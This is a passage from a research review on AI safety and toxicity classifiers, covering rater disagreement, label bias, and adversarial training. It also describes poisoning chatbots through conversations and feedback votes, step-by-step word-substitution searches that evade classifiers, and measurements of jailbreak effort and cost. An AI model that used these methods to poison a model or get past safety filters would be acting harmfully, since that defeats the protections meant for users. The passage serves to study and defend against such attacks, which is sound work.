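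Lying doesn't seem to be the main reason users and crowdworkers disagree about flagged replies. Crowdworkers rated as good 45.8% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate. If most of the disputed flags were malicious, this share should be much higher in adversarial conversations, but it was 50% there and 44% in the others. The researchers conclude that much of the feedback was genuine, even from people abusing the chatbot. Many of the disputed flags must therefore come from mistakes or honest differences of opinion.

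The conversations were more useful than the thumbs ratings. The researchers had crowdworkers label some of the conversations and retrained BlenderBot's safety classifier on the result. Its unsafe-class F1 on conversations from the public site rose from 51.4 to 98.4, though this exaggerates the gain because the old classifier had been filtering the site's replies. On the 2019 attacks, F1 fell from 86.2 to 78.7.

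### Users who poison a chatbot

The same problem arises when a chatbot learns from the public. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) simulated malicious users talking to two small chatbots that were later retrained on their conversations. The attackers could make a chatbot more abusive in general or only when a particular phrase came up. The chatbots often responded to harmless messages with abuse only when a large share of the conversations was poisoned, and the chatbot that had been trained on more carefully chosen conversations was harder to corrupt.

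Removing toxic conversations before retraining stopped most of this. But when the attackers disguised their messages, the toxicity classifier used for filtering missed them, and much of the toxicity came back. Also running the classifier on the chatbot's replies reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Weeks and colleagues did not model individual users, so they couldn't test whether a user's record would have exposed them as an attacker.

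An attacker may not need to write the harmful text. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user could change a language model's answers to everyone else by voting on the model's own answers. The changed answers included false facts and less secure code. The user broke no rules of the feedback system, so no individual vote looked wrong.

Some moderation systems also accept corrections without retraining. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tested how language models revise their verdicts after reading comments in the style of a human annotator. Across tests with two small models, comments arguing for the wrong label lowered accuracy by 26% on average, while comments arguing for the right one raised it by 15%. A moderator that ignored all comments would avoid this harm but lose the benefit of honest corrections.

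### Honest disagreement about safety

Filters for dishonest raters assume that a message has a correct label and that honest raters will mostly choose it. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested how much people agree. They recruited 123 Americans, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, and had each of them judge the same 350 of the conversations in which people had tried to provoke LaMDA. Most datasets have only three to five raters per item.

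The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 still disagreed often. Just over 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure".

A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe. The experts write the rules for raters, so they may notice violations that other people miss, but they may also be applying a stricter standard than the public wants. Either way, a classifier's measured error rate could change substantially depending on whose labels the developer uses.

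Majority voting hides disagreement among raters. Suppose 40% of people would find a message unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe about 35% of the time, so the label depends largely on which raters were chosen. With 101 raters, the majority will call it safe 98% of the time, which makes the label stable but doesn't show that 40% of people would find the message unsafe.

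Outvoted raters are not always a random selection. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how different demographic groups judge safety and found that most groups considered some messages unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. A classifier trained on the majority's labels would not learn from those objections.

However, demographics only roughly predict who will object. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters' labelling behaviour and moral values predict their safety labels better than broad demographic categories do. Both kinds of data are expensive to collect.

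### Filters that remove the minority

A rater who often disagrees with everyone else could be lying, careless or a sincere member of a minority. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to tell sincere disagreement from error. A filter might, for example, remove anyone who disagrees with its model on at least five messages out of ten. It would almost certainly remove a label-flipper who disagrees 80% of the time. An honest rater who disagrees 20% of the time would have only a 3% chance of removal, but one who disagrees 35% of the time would have a 25% chance. If one community's standards differ from the model's, the filter will remove its members much more often than other raters.

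Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters that rank raters by how reliable they seem from their labels alone. They checked the filters against the raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped from DICES, and ran the same check on an opinion survey of crowdworkers. The filters often removed honest raters who disagreed and kept many of the bad ones. The best results came from removing fewer than 5% of raters, even though 15% of those in DICES and 19% in the survey were bad. Removing more made the remaining labels less representative of the honest raters' answers.

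The filters performed well against simulated raters who answered at random. But most real bad raters had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A rater who marks every conversation safe will agree with the majority most of the time, so a filter based on agreement may score that person as more reliable than a thoughtful dissenter.

The second finding is partly circular for DICES, because repeating one label was one of the reasons for dropping a rater. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using evidence other than agreement, such as how long raters take or their answers to test questions that have an unambiguous answer. This advice still seems sound, because neither measure depends on the majority being right about difficult messages.

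Another approach, the statistical model *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), estimates a separate true label for each group of raters, along with the probability that each rater is giving their group's honest answer. A rater who disagrees with the overall majority but agrees with their own group can still count as reliable. On simulated data, the model's reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumes one correct label for everyone.

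Recovering a small group's view takes many labels per message. When a group made up 30% of the raters, five labels per message were enough to recover its view with 92% accuracy, but when it made up 10%, even 15 weren't enough. On real data, the method improved predictions of how people rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think opinions about offensiveness in that dataset varied more from person to person than from group to group.

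Developers using the method also need to know who belongs to which group. Ivey and colleagues suggest that they could instead group people by how they label. This would be risky on a public service, because dishonest users who labelled alike could look like a minority with its own sincere view.

### Soft labels

A developer can also keep the disagreement in the training data by using soft labels, which let the classifier's target be any number between 0 and 1. If one of three raters calls a message unsafe, majority voting makes the target 0, while a soft label that averages the votes equally makes it 0.33. If the developer trusts the dissenter more and weights the three raters 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the target becomes 0.6.

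In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to choose the weights for each message. Training alternates between the two models. The classifier learns from the weighted labels, then the second model adjusts the weights to reduce the classifier's errors on 1,000 messages with checked labels. These messages are grouped by topic and correct label, and the adjustments concentrate on whichever group has the worst results.

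For the main tests, three people and three language models had labelled each of 28,194 chatbot replies as toxic or not. The scores are accuracy in percent:

| Training labels | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Simple soft labels | 85.5 | 62.6 |
| Only the 1,000 checked messages | 85.0 | 67.1 |
| Soft labels with learned weights | 89.8 | 77.8 |

On average, simple soft labels clearly beat majority votes. The learned weights helped most on the worst group, where a classifier had probably been relying on a phrase that usually appears in harmless replies.

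Surprisingly, the third row shows that a thousand checked labels gave better results than majority votes on 28 times as many messages. But on the other task, sorting questions into 15 categories, the checked messages alone gave only 65.3%, compared with 73.8% for majority votes and 78.4% for learned weights. A small trusted set might still be what the SafetyMix filters lack, because the developer could compare users' labels with it and dishonest users couldn't corrupt it. Cheng and colleagues didn't test their method on deliberately false labels, though.

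Learning the weights doesn't protect minority opinions either. The method assumes that each message has one correct label, and whoever checks the 1,000 messages decides what it is. The "worst group" is a group of messages, not of people. Simple soft labels do preserve the split among raters, but only until a developer sets a threshold on the score and each message is again either flagged or not.

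### Dialect and identity terms

When most raters make the same mistake, a classifier trained on their labels can repeat it, as with false positives on minority dialects. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so at least part of the problem came from the labels. The same year, Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

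In later work, Sap and colleagues found that raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. These raters may all have answered honestly. But if they are the majority, a filter based on agreement will keep them and may remove the raters who understand the dialect. Adding more raters like them would only make the wrong label look more certain.

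Newer tests still find the bias. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a widely used open toxicity classifier and found that its average score was 1.8 times higher for African American English than for standard American English. A gap in average scores doesn't show how many harmless messages the classifier would flag, because that depends on the threshold. Ghimire argues that the threshold is part of the problem, since a single threshold that looks neutral turns the difference in scores into unequal treatment.

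The bias can also reach a chatbot through its training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training according to what people are expected to prefer. The models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for text in African American Language, and they often gave it lower scores than equivalent text in mainstream English. They also favoured replies in mainstream English when the user had written in African American Language.

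Identity terms cause a related error. If "gay" or "Muslim" appears mostly in abusive training messages, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Researchers had shown this by 2018 and proposed measuring it with artificial test sentences, as HateCheck later did. Newer models can still make this mistake. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of a message in which someone says that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. The general-purpose language models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged the message, while Gemma-2-9B correctly didn't.

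Label-flipping edits are a natural remedy here, but they can't help when the right label depends on who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits four moderation models, including OpenAI's and Meta's, on slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves. Under the audit's interpretation of Meta's hate policy, these messages should be allowed. A classifier that receives only the text may lack the information to determine whether the writer belongs to the group, and so may the people who labelled its training data.

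## Trained attackers with tools and the measurement of rare failures

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the fullest attempt so far to bring a text filter's failures close to zero. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, wanted a classifier that would almost never miss a description of physical injury in a story, even when skilled people were trying to get one past it. People disagree less about what counts as an injury than about what is offensive, which makes it much easier to tell the classifier's mistakes from its raters'. Redwood fell well short of its goal, but it measured the remaining failures more carefully than the toxicity studies had.

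### A filter for injuries

In Redwood's system, a language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. The classifier scored the new sentence, and if the score was too high, the system generated another, up to 100 times. A sentence counted as injurious if its most natural reading introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or cut, and illness and death counted.

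The method should carry over to toxicity fairly well. In both cases, unsafe text is rare, only a person can say for certain whether a sentence is unsafe, and researchers improve the classifier by paying people to find what it misses. Ziegler and colleagues name the 2019 crowdworker rounds as the closest earlier work.

The results may carry over less well to toxicity classifiers. Redwood's labellers disagreed on only 0.4% of ordinary test examples, far less than raters disagree about offence, although the figure rose to 10.2% on attacks. Redwood's filter also screened machine-generated sentences, so it could reject any doubtful one and request another, which a filter on users' messages can't do.

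### By hand, by paraphrase and with a tool

The classifier was a DeBERTa model, a relative of BERT, with 304 million parameters. The researchers first trained it on 166,210 labelled examples, about 10% of them injurious. They counted any example that a labeller marked "unsure" as injurious. They then collected three sets of attacks:

- **By hand.** Contractors wrote both the story and its last sentence. They could see the classifier's exact score, so they knew when a change was helping, and could submit an example once the score fell below 5%.
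- **By paraphrase.** The language model GPT-3 rewrote the handwritten attacks with new names and details. The researchers kept the versions that the classifier passed, and people labelled them. This was much faster than writing new attacks.
- **With a tool.** Contractors started from an injurious example and edited it. The tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. When a contractor clicked on one, a second language model suggested plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractor had to judge whether the injury was still there.

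| Attack | Training examples | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| By paraphrase | 12,514 | 21% |
| With the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

After each set, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the attacks so far. They removed one ordinary example for each attack they added, so all four classifiers had the same amount of training data. Any difference between them should therefore come from the kind of data, unlike in the 2019 rounds.

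### A threshold set by the quality of the stories

Instead of weighing missed injuries against false alarms, Ziegler and colleagues asked how strict the filter could be before the stories got noticeably worse. Contractors compared sentences from the filtered and unfiltered systems and chose the better one or called it a tie:

quality = share of comparisons the filtered system wins + ½ × share of ties

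A quality score of 50% means that filtering doesn't make the output worse. The researchers used the lowest threshold at which the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was above 48%. If the system found no acceptable sentence in 100 tries, they counted that as a loss, so a filter that rejected everything would have scored zero.

The resulting thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filter rejected a sentence even if the classifier gave it a 99.7% probability of being harmless. It flagged about a quarter of harmless sentences, which would be intolerable in a filter that blocked people's messages. But this system wrote another sentence whenever one was rejected, and quality was still above 49% when contractors compared the results on 5,000 new stories.

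This probably depends on the task. In the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), the interviewer pointed out that a story can continue in many equally good ways. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that such strict thresholds would reduce quality more on tasks with few good answers. He also expected that a long story written one filtered sentence at a time would become rather boring, a problem that the comparisons of single sentences couldn't detect.

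A chatbot that answers questions has less freedom to refuse them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study from Anthropic, describes an early filter, designed to prioritize robustness, that would have refused about 44% of the traffic on the company's chat service.

### Two misses or three

To test the classifiers on ordinary text, the researchers collected 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 were injurious.

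| Training data | Injurious examples missed | Harmless examples flagged | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| Plus handwritten attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Plus attacks with the tool | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

Training on attacks had no detectable effect here. The strict threshold had already reduced the misses to two before the first attack, so there was almost no room to measure an improvement.

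The miss rate, 2 in 2,447 or 0.08%, is the share of injuries that get past the filter. A reader of the stories would care more about the share of accepted sentences that contain an injury, which is much lower because most sentences are harmless. But counting injuries among the accepted test sentences could understate this share, because when a story is heading towards violence, the system may need 20 tries to find an acceptable sentence, and each try is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury.

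Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each accepted sentence a weight of 1/a, where a is the share of possible continuations of that story that the filter accepts. If the filter accepts one in 20 continuations of a story, an accepted sentence from that story counts 20 times. The weighted estimates were 3.0 injuries per 100,000 accepted sentences before training on attacks and 2.2 afterwards. The intervals around both estimates start at zero and overlap almost completely. The researchers warn that the intervals may still be too narrow, since a single missed injury with a high weight could raise the estimate substantially.

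### How many examples a rare failure takes

Suppose a classifier misses a share p of unsafe examples, and a tester tries n of them at random. The chance of seeing no misses at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small

With no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

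If the classifier had caught all 2,447 of Redwood's injurious examples, that would have shown only that its miss rate was below about 1 in 800. To show a miss rate below 1 in 100,000, it would have to catch about 300,000 injurious examples without a miss. At the rate injuries appeared in Redwood's ordinary text, people would have to label about 12 million examples to find that many.

The bound is higher if a classifier misses any examples. With two misses, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 0.01% to 0.3%, and with three it is about 0.03% to 0.36%. The table therefore doesn't show that the classifier with the best result is better than the one with the worst. Even if training on attacks had halved the miss rate, a tester using a separate sample for each classifier would have needed nearly 60,000 injurious examples per sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

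Labelling errors also matter more as failures become rarer. Two labellers disagreed on 391 of the ordinary test examples, and a third person settled those cases. The four classifiers missed only four different examples between them, so a handful of wrong labels would outnumber the misses. On rereading those four examples, the researchers thought only one was clearly injurious, and the final classifier had caught it. For toxicity, where raters disagree far more, a claimed miss rate of 1 in 100,000 would depend as much on the labels as on the classifier.

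The 3/n rule also assumes that the test examples are a random sample of the messages the filter will receive in use, which isn't true when an attacker chooses the messages.

### Minutes per successful attack

Redwood's other main measure was how long contractors took to find an injury that the classifier missed. For the tests with the tool, each contractor faced a different classifier each day, in random order and without knowing which one. Contractors clocked in and out, and the software stopped the clock after five minutes of inactivity. Other people then checked that each successful attack described an injury. The average time is total working time divided by the number of confirmed successes.

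| | Before training on attacks | After all three sets of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, so the doubling is well established, unlike any result from the test on ordinary text. But its practical effect is modest. In eight hours with the tool, a contractor would still find about 18 failures in the final classifier, down from 37 in the original.

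The tool made contractors 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, and they found the task much more frustrating without it. It is useful for testing as well as for collecting data, because a developer who tests only with unaided attackers will overestimate how much work an attacker with good tools has to do.

The attackers had an unrealistic advantage because they wrote the final sentence themselves, so some of their successes were sentences the story generator would probably never have produced. In the interview with AXRP, Ziegler said the team had considered counting only sentences the generator might write, but this would have complicated the contractors' job and yielded less data.

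### A fixed set of attacks or a new search

Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the attacks that had beaten the others. Later classifiers missed fewer of the attacks that had beaten earlier ones. The attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, which suggests that most of its weaknesses were left over from earlier classifiers rather than introduced by training.

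A miss rate on a fixed set is easy to measure again but, as with the 2019 attacks, it doesn't show how an attacker would adapt to the classifier. Timing a new search includes that adaptation, but the result depends on who is searching. According to Ziegler, the contractors repeatedly used a handful of strategies, and there were almost certainly others. An average time also counts every success equally, regardless of severity. Most of the contractors' successes against the final classifier only implied an injury, while attacks on the original were often more blatant. When one researcher rated ten attacks on each of four classifiers without knowing which classifier each attack had targeted, those on the later classifiers were somewhat milder. Forty attacks and one rater provide little evidence, but if the pattern is real, the average time understates the improvement.

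It can also make a filter look safer than it is, because people may be able to copy an attack in seconds even if it took a day to find.

The failure rate on random samples and the time an attacker needs to find a failure measure different risks, so neither can replace the other. Before training on attacks, the filtered system let through roughly one injury in 33,000 accepted sentences, so someone checking its output at random would have to read about that many to find one. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes to find one. The failure rate is more useful to a developer worried about accidents in heavy use, and the attack time is more useful to one worried about deliberate attack.

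### Redwood's reassessment

In the interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". A month later, writing as dmz (2022) in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, he was more critical. He said the team regretted the tone of its original announcement, which had given a misleading impression of how much it had achieved. Training on attacks had not reduced failures on ordinary text or eliminated blatant failures.

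Nate Thomas, another co-author of the paper, later used the tool to write a sentence in which a character unmistakably dies. This took him about 40 minutes, and the classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below even the strict threshold.

A follow-up analysis suggests that this happened because training raised the scores of many attacks just enough to cross a threshold of about 0.2%, without teaching the classifier to recognise the injuries. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier would have let through more than 99% of a held-back set of attacks made with the tool, although most of them were injurious.

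Ziegler suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier picking up on telltale signs of the contractors' attacks, such as odd wording left by the tool. The time contractors took to find a failure without the tool also doubled, which is some evidence against this. But the same contractors had supplied the training data, so the classifier could have learned their favourite strategies instead.

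In the post, the team blames several of its own choices. It told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which led them to borderline cases. It could have rewarded blatant injuries instead. It also updated the target only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could keep using a trick long after the data contained plenty of examples of it. Smaller and more frequent rounds might have forced them to find new tricks, as the 20 rounds on ten paragraphs suggest.

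Because of these mistakes, Ziegler doesn't think the project shows that the method fails. That seems fair, but the case for the method then depends on improvements that nobody had yet tried on this task. When a commenter asked why the project was ending if he had so many ideas for fixing it, he replied that the fixes would mean starting almost from scratch and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks. Another commenter, Nathan Helm-Burger, thought the post was perhaps too hard on the work, which hadn't necessarily failed just because it was unfinished.

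### Whether a larger model would have done better

The classifier was small even for 2022, and some of its errors plainly came from misunderstanding the text. In a reply to dmz, Quintin Pope reported giving Thomas's sentence to GPT-3, a much larger model. GPT-3 also missed the death when asked directly, but it answered correctly when told to go through the text step by step.

Thomas objected that this was unsurprising, because he had written the sentence to fool one particular classifier. He thought the relevant test was how easily someone with the same tool could fool GPT-3. Pope answered that the sentence had also fooled GPT-3 when it was asked directly, so the reasoning must have made the difference, but he agreed that somebody should try attacking a classifier that reasons. He also pointed out that a model answering yes or no after reasoning has no score on which to set a strict threshold.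 One could run it several times and flag the text if enough of the answers are yes, or, as Sam Marks suggested, train a classifier to read the reasoning along with the story.

Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to improve the results substantially but not to change the overall situation much, because even the best models of the time misunderstood things that people grasp easily. Later evidence partly supports both views. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a study by the nonprofit FAR.AI, found that larger language models became clearly more robust when trained on attacks, but that size alone helped little.

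The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared chatbots' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The report compared whole systems, not classifiers of different sizes, so it is indirect evidence about Redwood's filter. Still, it suggests that better reading ability alone is unlikely to solve the problem. To settle Pope and Thomas's disagreement, researchers could give a modern classifier the same training and time the same attackers, using the same tool, against it.

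### Hours, queries and dollars

Testers now commonly measure an attacker's effort when they test chatbots' defences, usually against requests for dangerous information. They often look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method of attack that works on most harmful requests about a subject.

The AI Security Institute reports that its experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for a leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The first attack was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent inventing it, and each figure comes from a single search. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Xander Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". He attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in defences, including separate classifiers, and much less to smarter models.

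Even the total time attackers spend can be uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that people spent 4,720 hours attacking one of its systems, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The interval is wide partly because the estimate relies on a survey of the attackers.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore prefer to count serious failures per thousand queries from attackers. They call a failure serious if one attack gets detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions. This corrects for the fact that some systems received far more attempts than others:

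| System | Serious failures | Attackers' queries | Failures per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Classifier that reads the reply with the prompt | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find. But its place at the top of this ranking is less certain than these results suggest. At the previous generation's failure rate, its 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The queries also aren't independent trials, since an attacker may spend thousands of them refining a single idea. In addition, the rules, rewards and half of the questions changed between the earlier and later tests.

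The attackers' skill matters here, as it did at Redwood. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Other researchers measure how much computation an attack needs. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that a success rate after a fixed number of queries hides the real effort, because some attacks need vastly more computation per query than others. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak using software that automatically combines known kinds of attack. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5. The software found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI puts the likely cost above $14,000.

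That last figure, like the 3/n bound, is a limit on how easy success can be, derived from a search that found none. It applies only to this software, and FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out of it. On some of the models tested, an expert who could learn from each attempt found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

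## Machine-generated attacks and training against them

A program can attack a toxicity classifier without human contractors by making small changes to a toxic message until the classifier labels it non-toxic. These attacks reportedly succeed nearly every time against undefended classifiers, though some of the reported successes are false because the changes removed the toxicity. Training a classifier on the altered messages makes similar attacks much less successful, usually with a small loss in performance on ordinary text. It helps much less against other kinds of attack.

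### How the search works

Bespalov's group at Amazon built a family of search programs called ToxicTrap, which Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, describe in detail. The search starts from a toxic message that the classifier correctly flags, and then works as follows:

1. Replace each word in turn with a blank and record how much the classifier's score changes. This ranks the words by how much the classifier relies on them.
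2. Starting with the most important word, try a list of replacements and keep the one that moves the score furthest towards "harmless".
3. Reject any replacement that breaks rules meant to preserve the meaning. The new word must be the same part of speech, for example, and a separate model must rate the new sentence as similar to the old one.
4. Stop when the classifier passes the message or the program has changed as many words as it is allowed to.

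The replacements can be altered spellings, near-synonyms or both. Other programs add harmless text to a message to dilute the toxic part, and language models can write subtly toxic messages from scratch.

ToxicTrap needs the classifier's exact score after every change, typically about 50 times per message. An attacker who learns only whether a message got through has much less information to guide each change.

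### ToxicTrap before and after retraining

Bespalov and colleagues attacked two classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments and one trained on tweets. They then retrained each classifier with successful attacks added to its training data and searched for attacks again.

| Classifier | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, toxic or harmless | 99.3% | 60.3% |
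| Wikipedia, several labels | 98.8% | 71.7% |
| Tweets, three classes | 72.2% | 11.2% |

The second classifier can give a comment several labels at once, such as insult and threat. An attack on it succeeds only if every toxic label drops below 50% and the harmless label rises above 50%, but this stricter goal made almost no difference.

The lower starting figure for tweets is partly due to the search method. A slower method, which develops several altered versions of a message in parallel, fooled the same classifier 90% of the time, using 442 queries per message instead of 48. Bespalov and colleagues didn't report trying it on the retrained classifiers, so an attacker using it might succeed more often than the last column shows.

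Retraining did not measurably reduce performance on ordinary text. The tweet classifier's F1, averaged over its classes, was 0.730 before retraining and 0.738 after. Most attacks still worked on the multilabel classifier, but even there the search needed nearly twice as many queries.

The researchers also trained the tweet classifier on attacks from five older search programs, then tested it on ToxicTrap attacks, which they hadn't used in training. These attacks now succeeded only 6% to 8% of the time, but F1 on ordinary tweets fell to 0.685, and average recall fell from 71% to 64%.

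This is weaker evidence about unseen attacks than it looks, because the older programs, like ToxicTrap, swap synonyms and alter spelling. One of them combines the two in much the same way, with synonyms from the same source. The emoji attacks that Kirk and colleagues collected differed much more from the training data, and the earlier training gave almost no protection against them.

### When the program removes the toxicity

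A search program can't directly check whether its output is still toxic, so it relies on substitutes such as sentence similarity. But two sentences that differ by one word can be very similar and mean opposite things. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a complaint about a city's incompetent leaders, which a program changed into a remark about capable ones. The classifier correctly labelled the new sentence non-toxic, but the program counted it as a successful attack.

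Suppose an attack program records 98 successes in 100 attempts, but 11 of the 98 messages are no longer toxic. The classifier failed only 87 times. This overcount probably grows as classifiers improve, because once disguises stop working, removing the toxicity is the easiest way left to lower a message's toxicity score.

Zhu and colleagues measured the problem by running 25 search programs, 20 of them variants of ToxicTrap, against three classifiers. They put the output through four filters and had people judge a random sample of 200 messages at each stage.

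| Stage | Attacks left | Share of original | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 100% | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Without duplicates | 475,248 | 50.7% | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Without bad grammar | 425,048 | 45.4% | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Without unnatural text | 401,782 | 42.9% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Without harmless text | 264,672 | 28.3% | 94.2% | 86.0% |

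Only 28% of the attacks survived, mainly because nearly half of the raw output was duplicates. People judged only about 11% of the raw output to be harmless.

The last filter kept a message only if a language model and a toxicity classifier both classified it as toxic. It removed about 137,000 messages, roughly three quarters of which were actually toxic, based on the human samples. Because the filter relied on classifiers, it presumably discarded many of the subtlest attacks, which would have been the most useful for training.

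Training on the filtered attacks greatly reduced the number of attacks missed, and training on the unfiltered ones helped almost as much. A small BERT-type classifier missed 75.0% of the filtered test attacks before this training, 14.6% after training on filtered attacks, and 16.6% after training on an equal number of unfiltered ones. Detoxify's misses fell from 54.3% to 23.3% with filtered attacks and 22.9% with unfiltered ones. Filtering did help on ordinary comments, where the BERT-type classifier's F1 fell from 81.4 to 80.4 with filtered attacks and to 79.2 with unfiltered ones.

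Zhu and colleagues describe this as robustness to unseen attacks. The training and test messages differed, but both came from the same collection of programs, so the result mainly concerns new examples of familiar attacks.

Filtering did little to reduce false alarms. The researchers also ran the search in reverse, altering harmless messages until a classifier flagged them. The first classifier wrongly flagged 56% of these messages before training on attacks and 75% afterwards. When the researchers added harmless examples of this kind to the training data and repeated them to balance the toxic ones, this rate fell to 53%. The classifier then missed 16.3% of the toxic attacks, and its F1 on ordinary comments rose to 82.0, slightly above where it had started. Training on both kinds of attack therefore seems clearly better than collecting only toxic ones, which is what Dinan and colleagues did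 in 2019.

### Attacks designed for another classifier

Building attacks is slow, so testers often reuse attacks designed for a different classifier. Zhu and colleagues tried their Wikipedia attacks on four filters. Llama Guard missed 77% of them, Detoxify missed 36%, OpenAI's moderation service missed 22%, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that used GPT-3.5 as the judge, missed 9%. NeMo Guardrails also flagged 60% of the altered harmless comments, so its low miss rate came at least partly from flagging too much.

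These figures don't show how much damage the attacks did, because a filter may have missed the original message too. The high figure for Llama Guard is especially doubtful because its categories don't match the kinds of toxicity in the Wikipedia data.

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) found that attacks built for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers fooled Llama Guard 2 at most 15% of the time, counting an attack as a success only if the filter had classified the original text correctly. *Optimus* (2025), a study of how to keep toxicity out of chatbots during fine-tuning, cites similar evidence that attacks on older classifiers don't work well against those based on large language models.

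But when Furniturewala and Zubiaga aimed the attack directly at Llama Guard 2 using the model's internal calculations, the attack succeeded 80.5% of the time. A low success rate for reused attacks can therefore make a guard model look much more robust than it is.

### Training on noised text

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, assumed that an attacker can't see the classifier's scores. Their program uses a public collection of labelled comments to list words associated with toxicity. It then misspells those words wherever they appear in a message and copies harmless phrases from the message to its end. This reduced a BERT classifier's recall on Wikipedia comments from 91% to 60%.

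Ten readers did not rate the altered comments as significantly less toxic than the originals. But half of the 200 comments in this check were harmless to begin with, which made any loss of toxicity harder to detect.

The simplest defence is to run the same program on the training comments, keep their original labels and train the classifier on the result. This raised BERT's recall on attacked comments from 60% to 77%. On unaltered comments, recall fell by only 1 point, but F1 fell from 68.5 to 65.3, so the classifier raised more false alarms.

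The developer has to guess the attack in advance. In this test the guess was perfect because the same program altered both the training and the test comments, but a real attacker could use a different list of words.

### Restoring altered words

Kurita and colleagues' second defence doesn't require the attacker's word list, though it does require knowing roughly how the attacker alters words. They built it in three steps:

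1. Take a large body of ordinary web text and comments, alter the spelling of 70% of the words and hide another portion completely.
2. Train a model, called a denoising autoencoder, to predict the original words from the remaining letters and the rest of the sentence. The sentence matters because people can use a harmless word in place of a swear word that looks like it.
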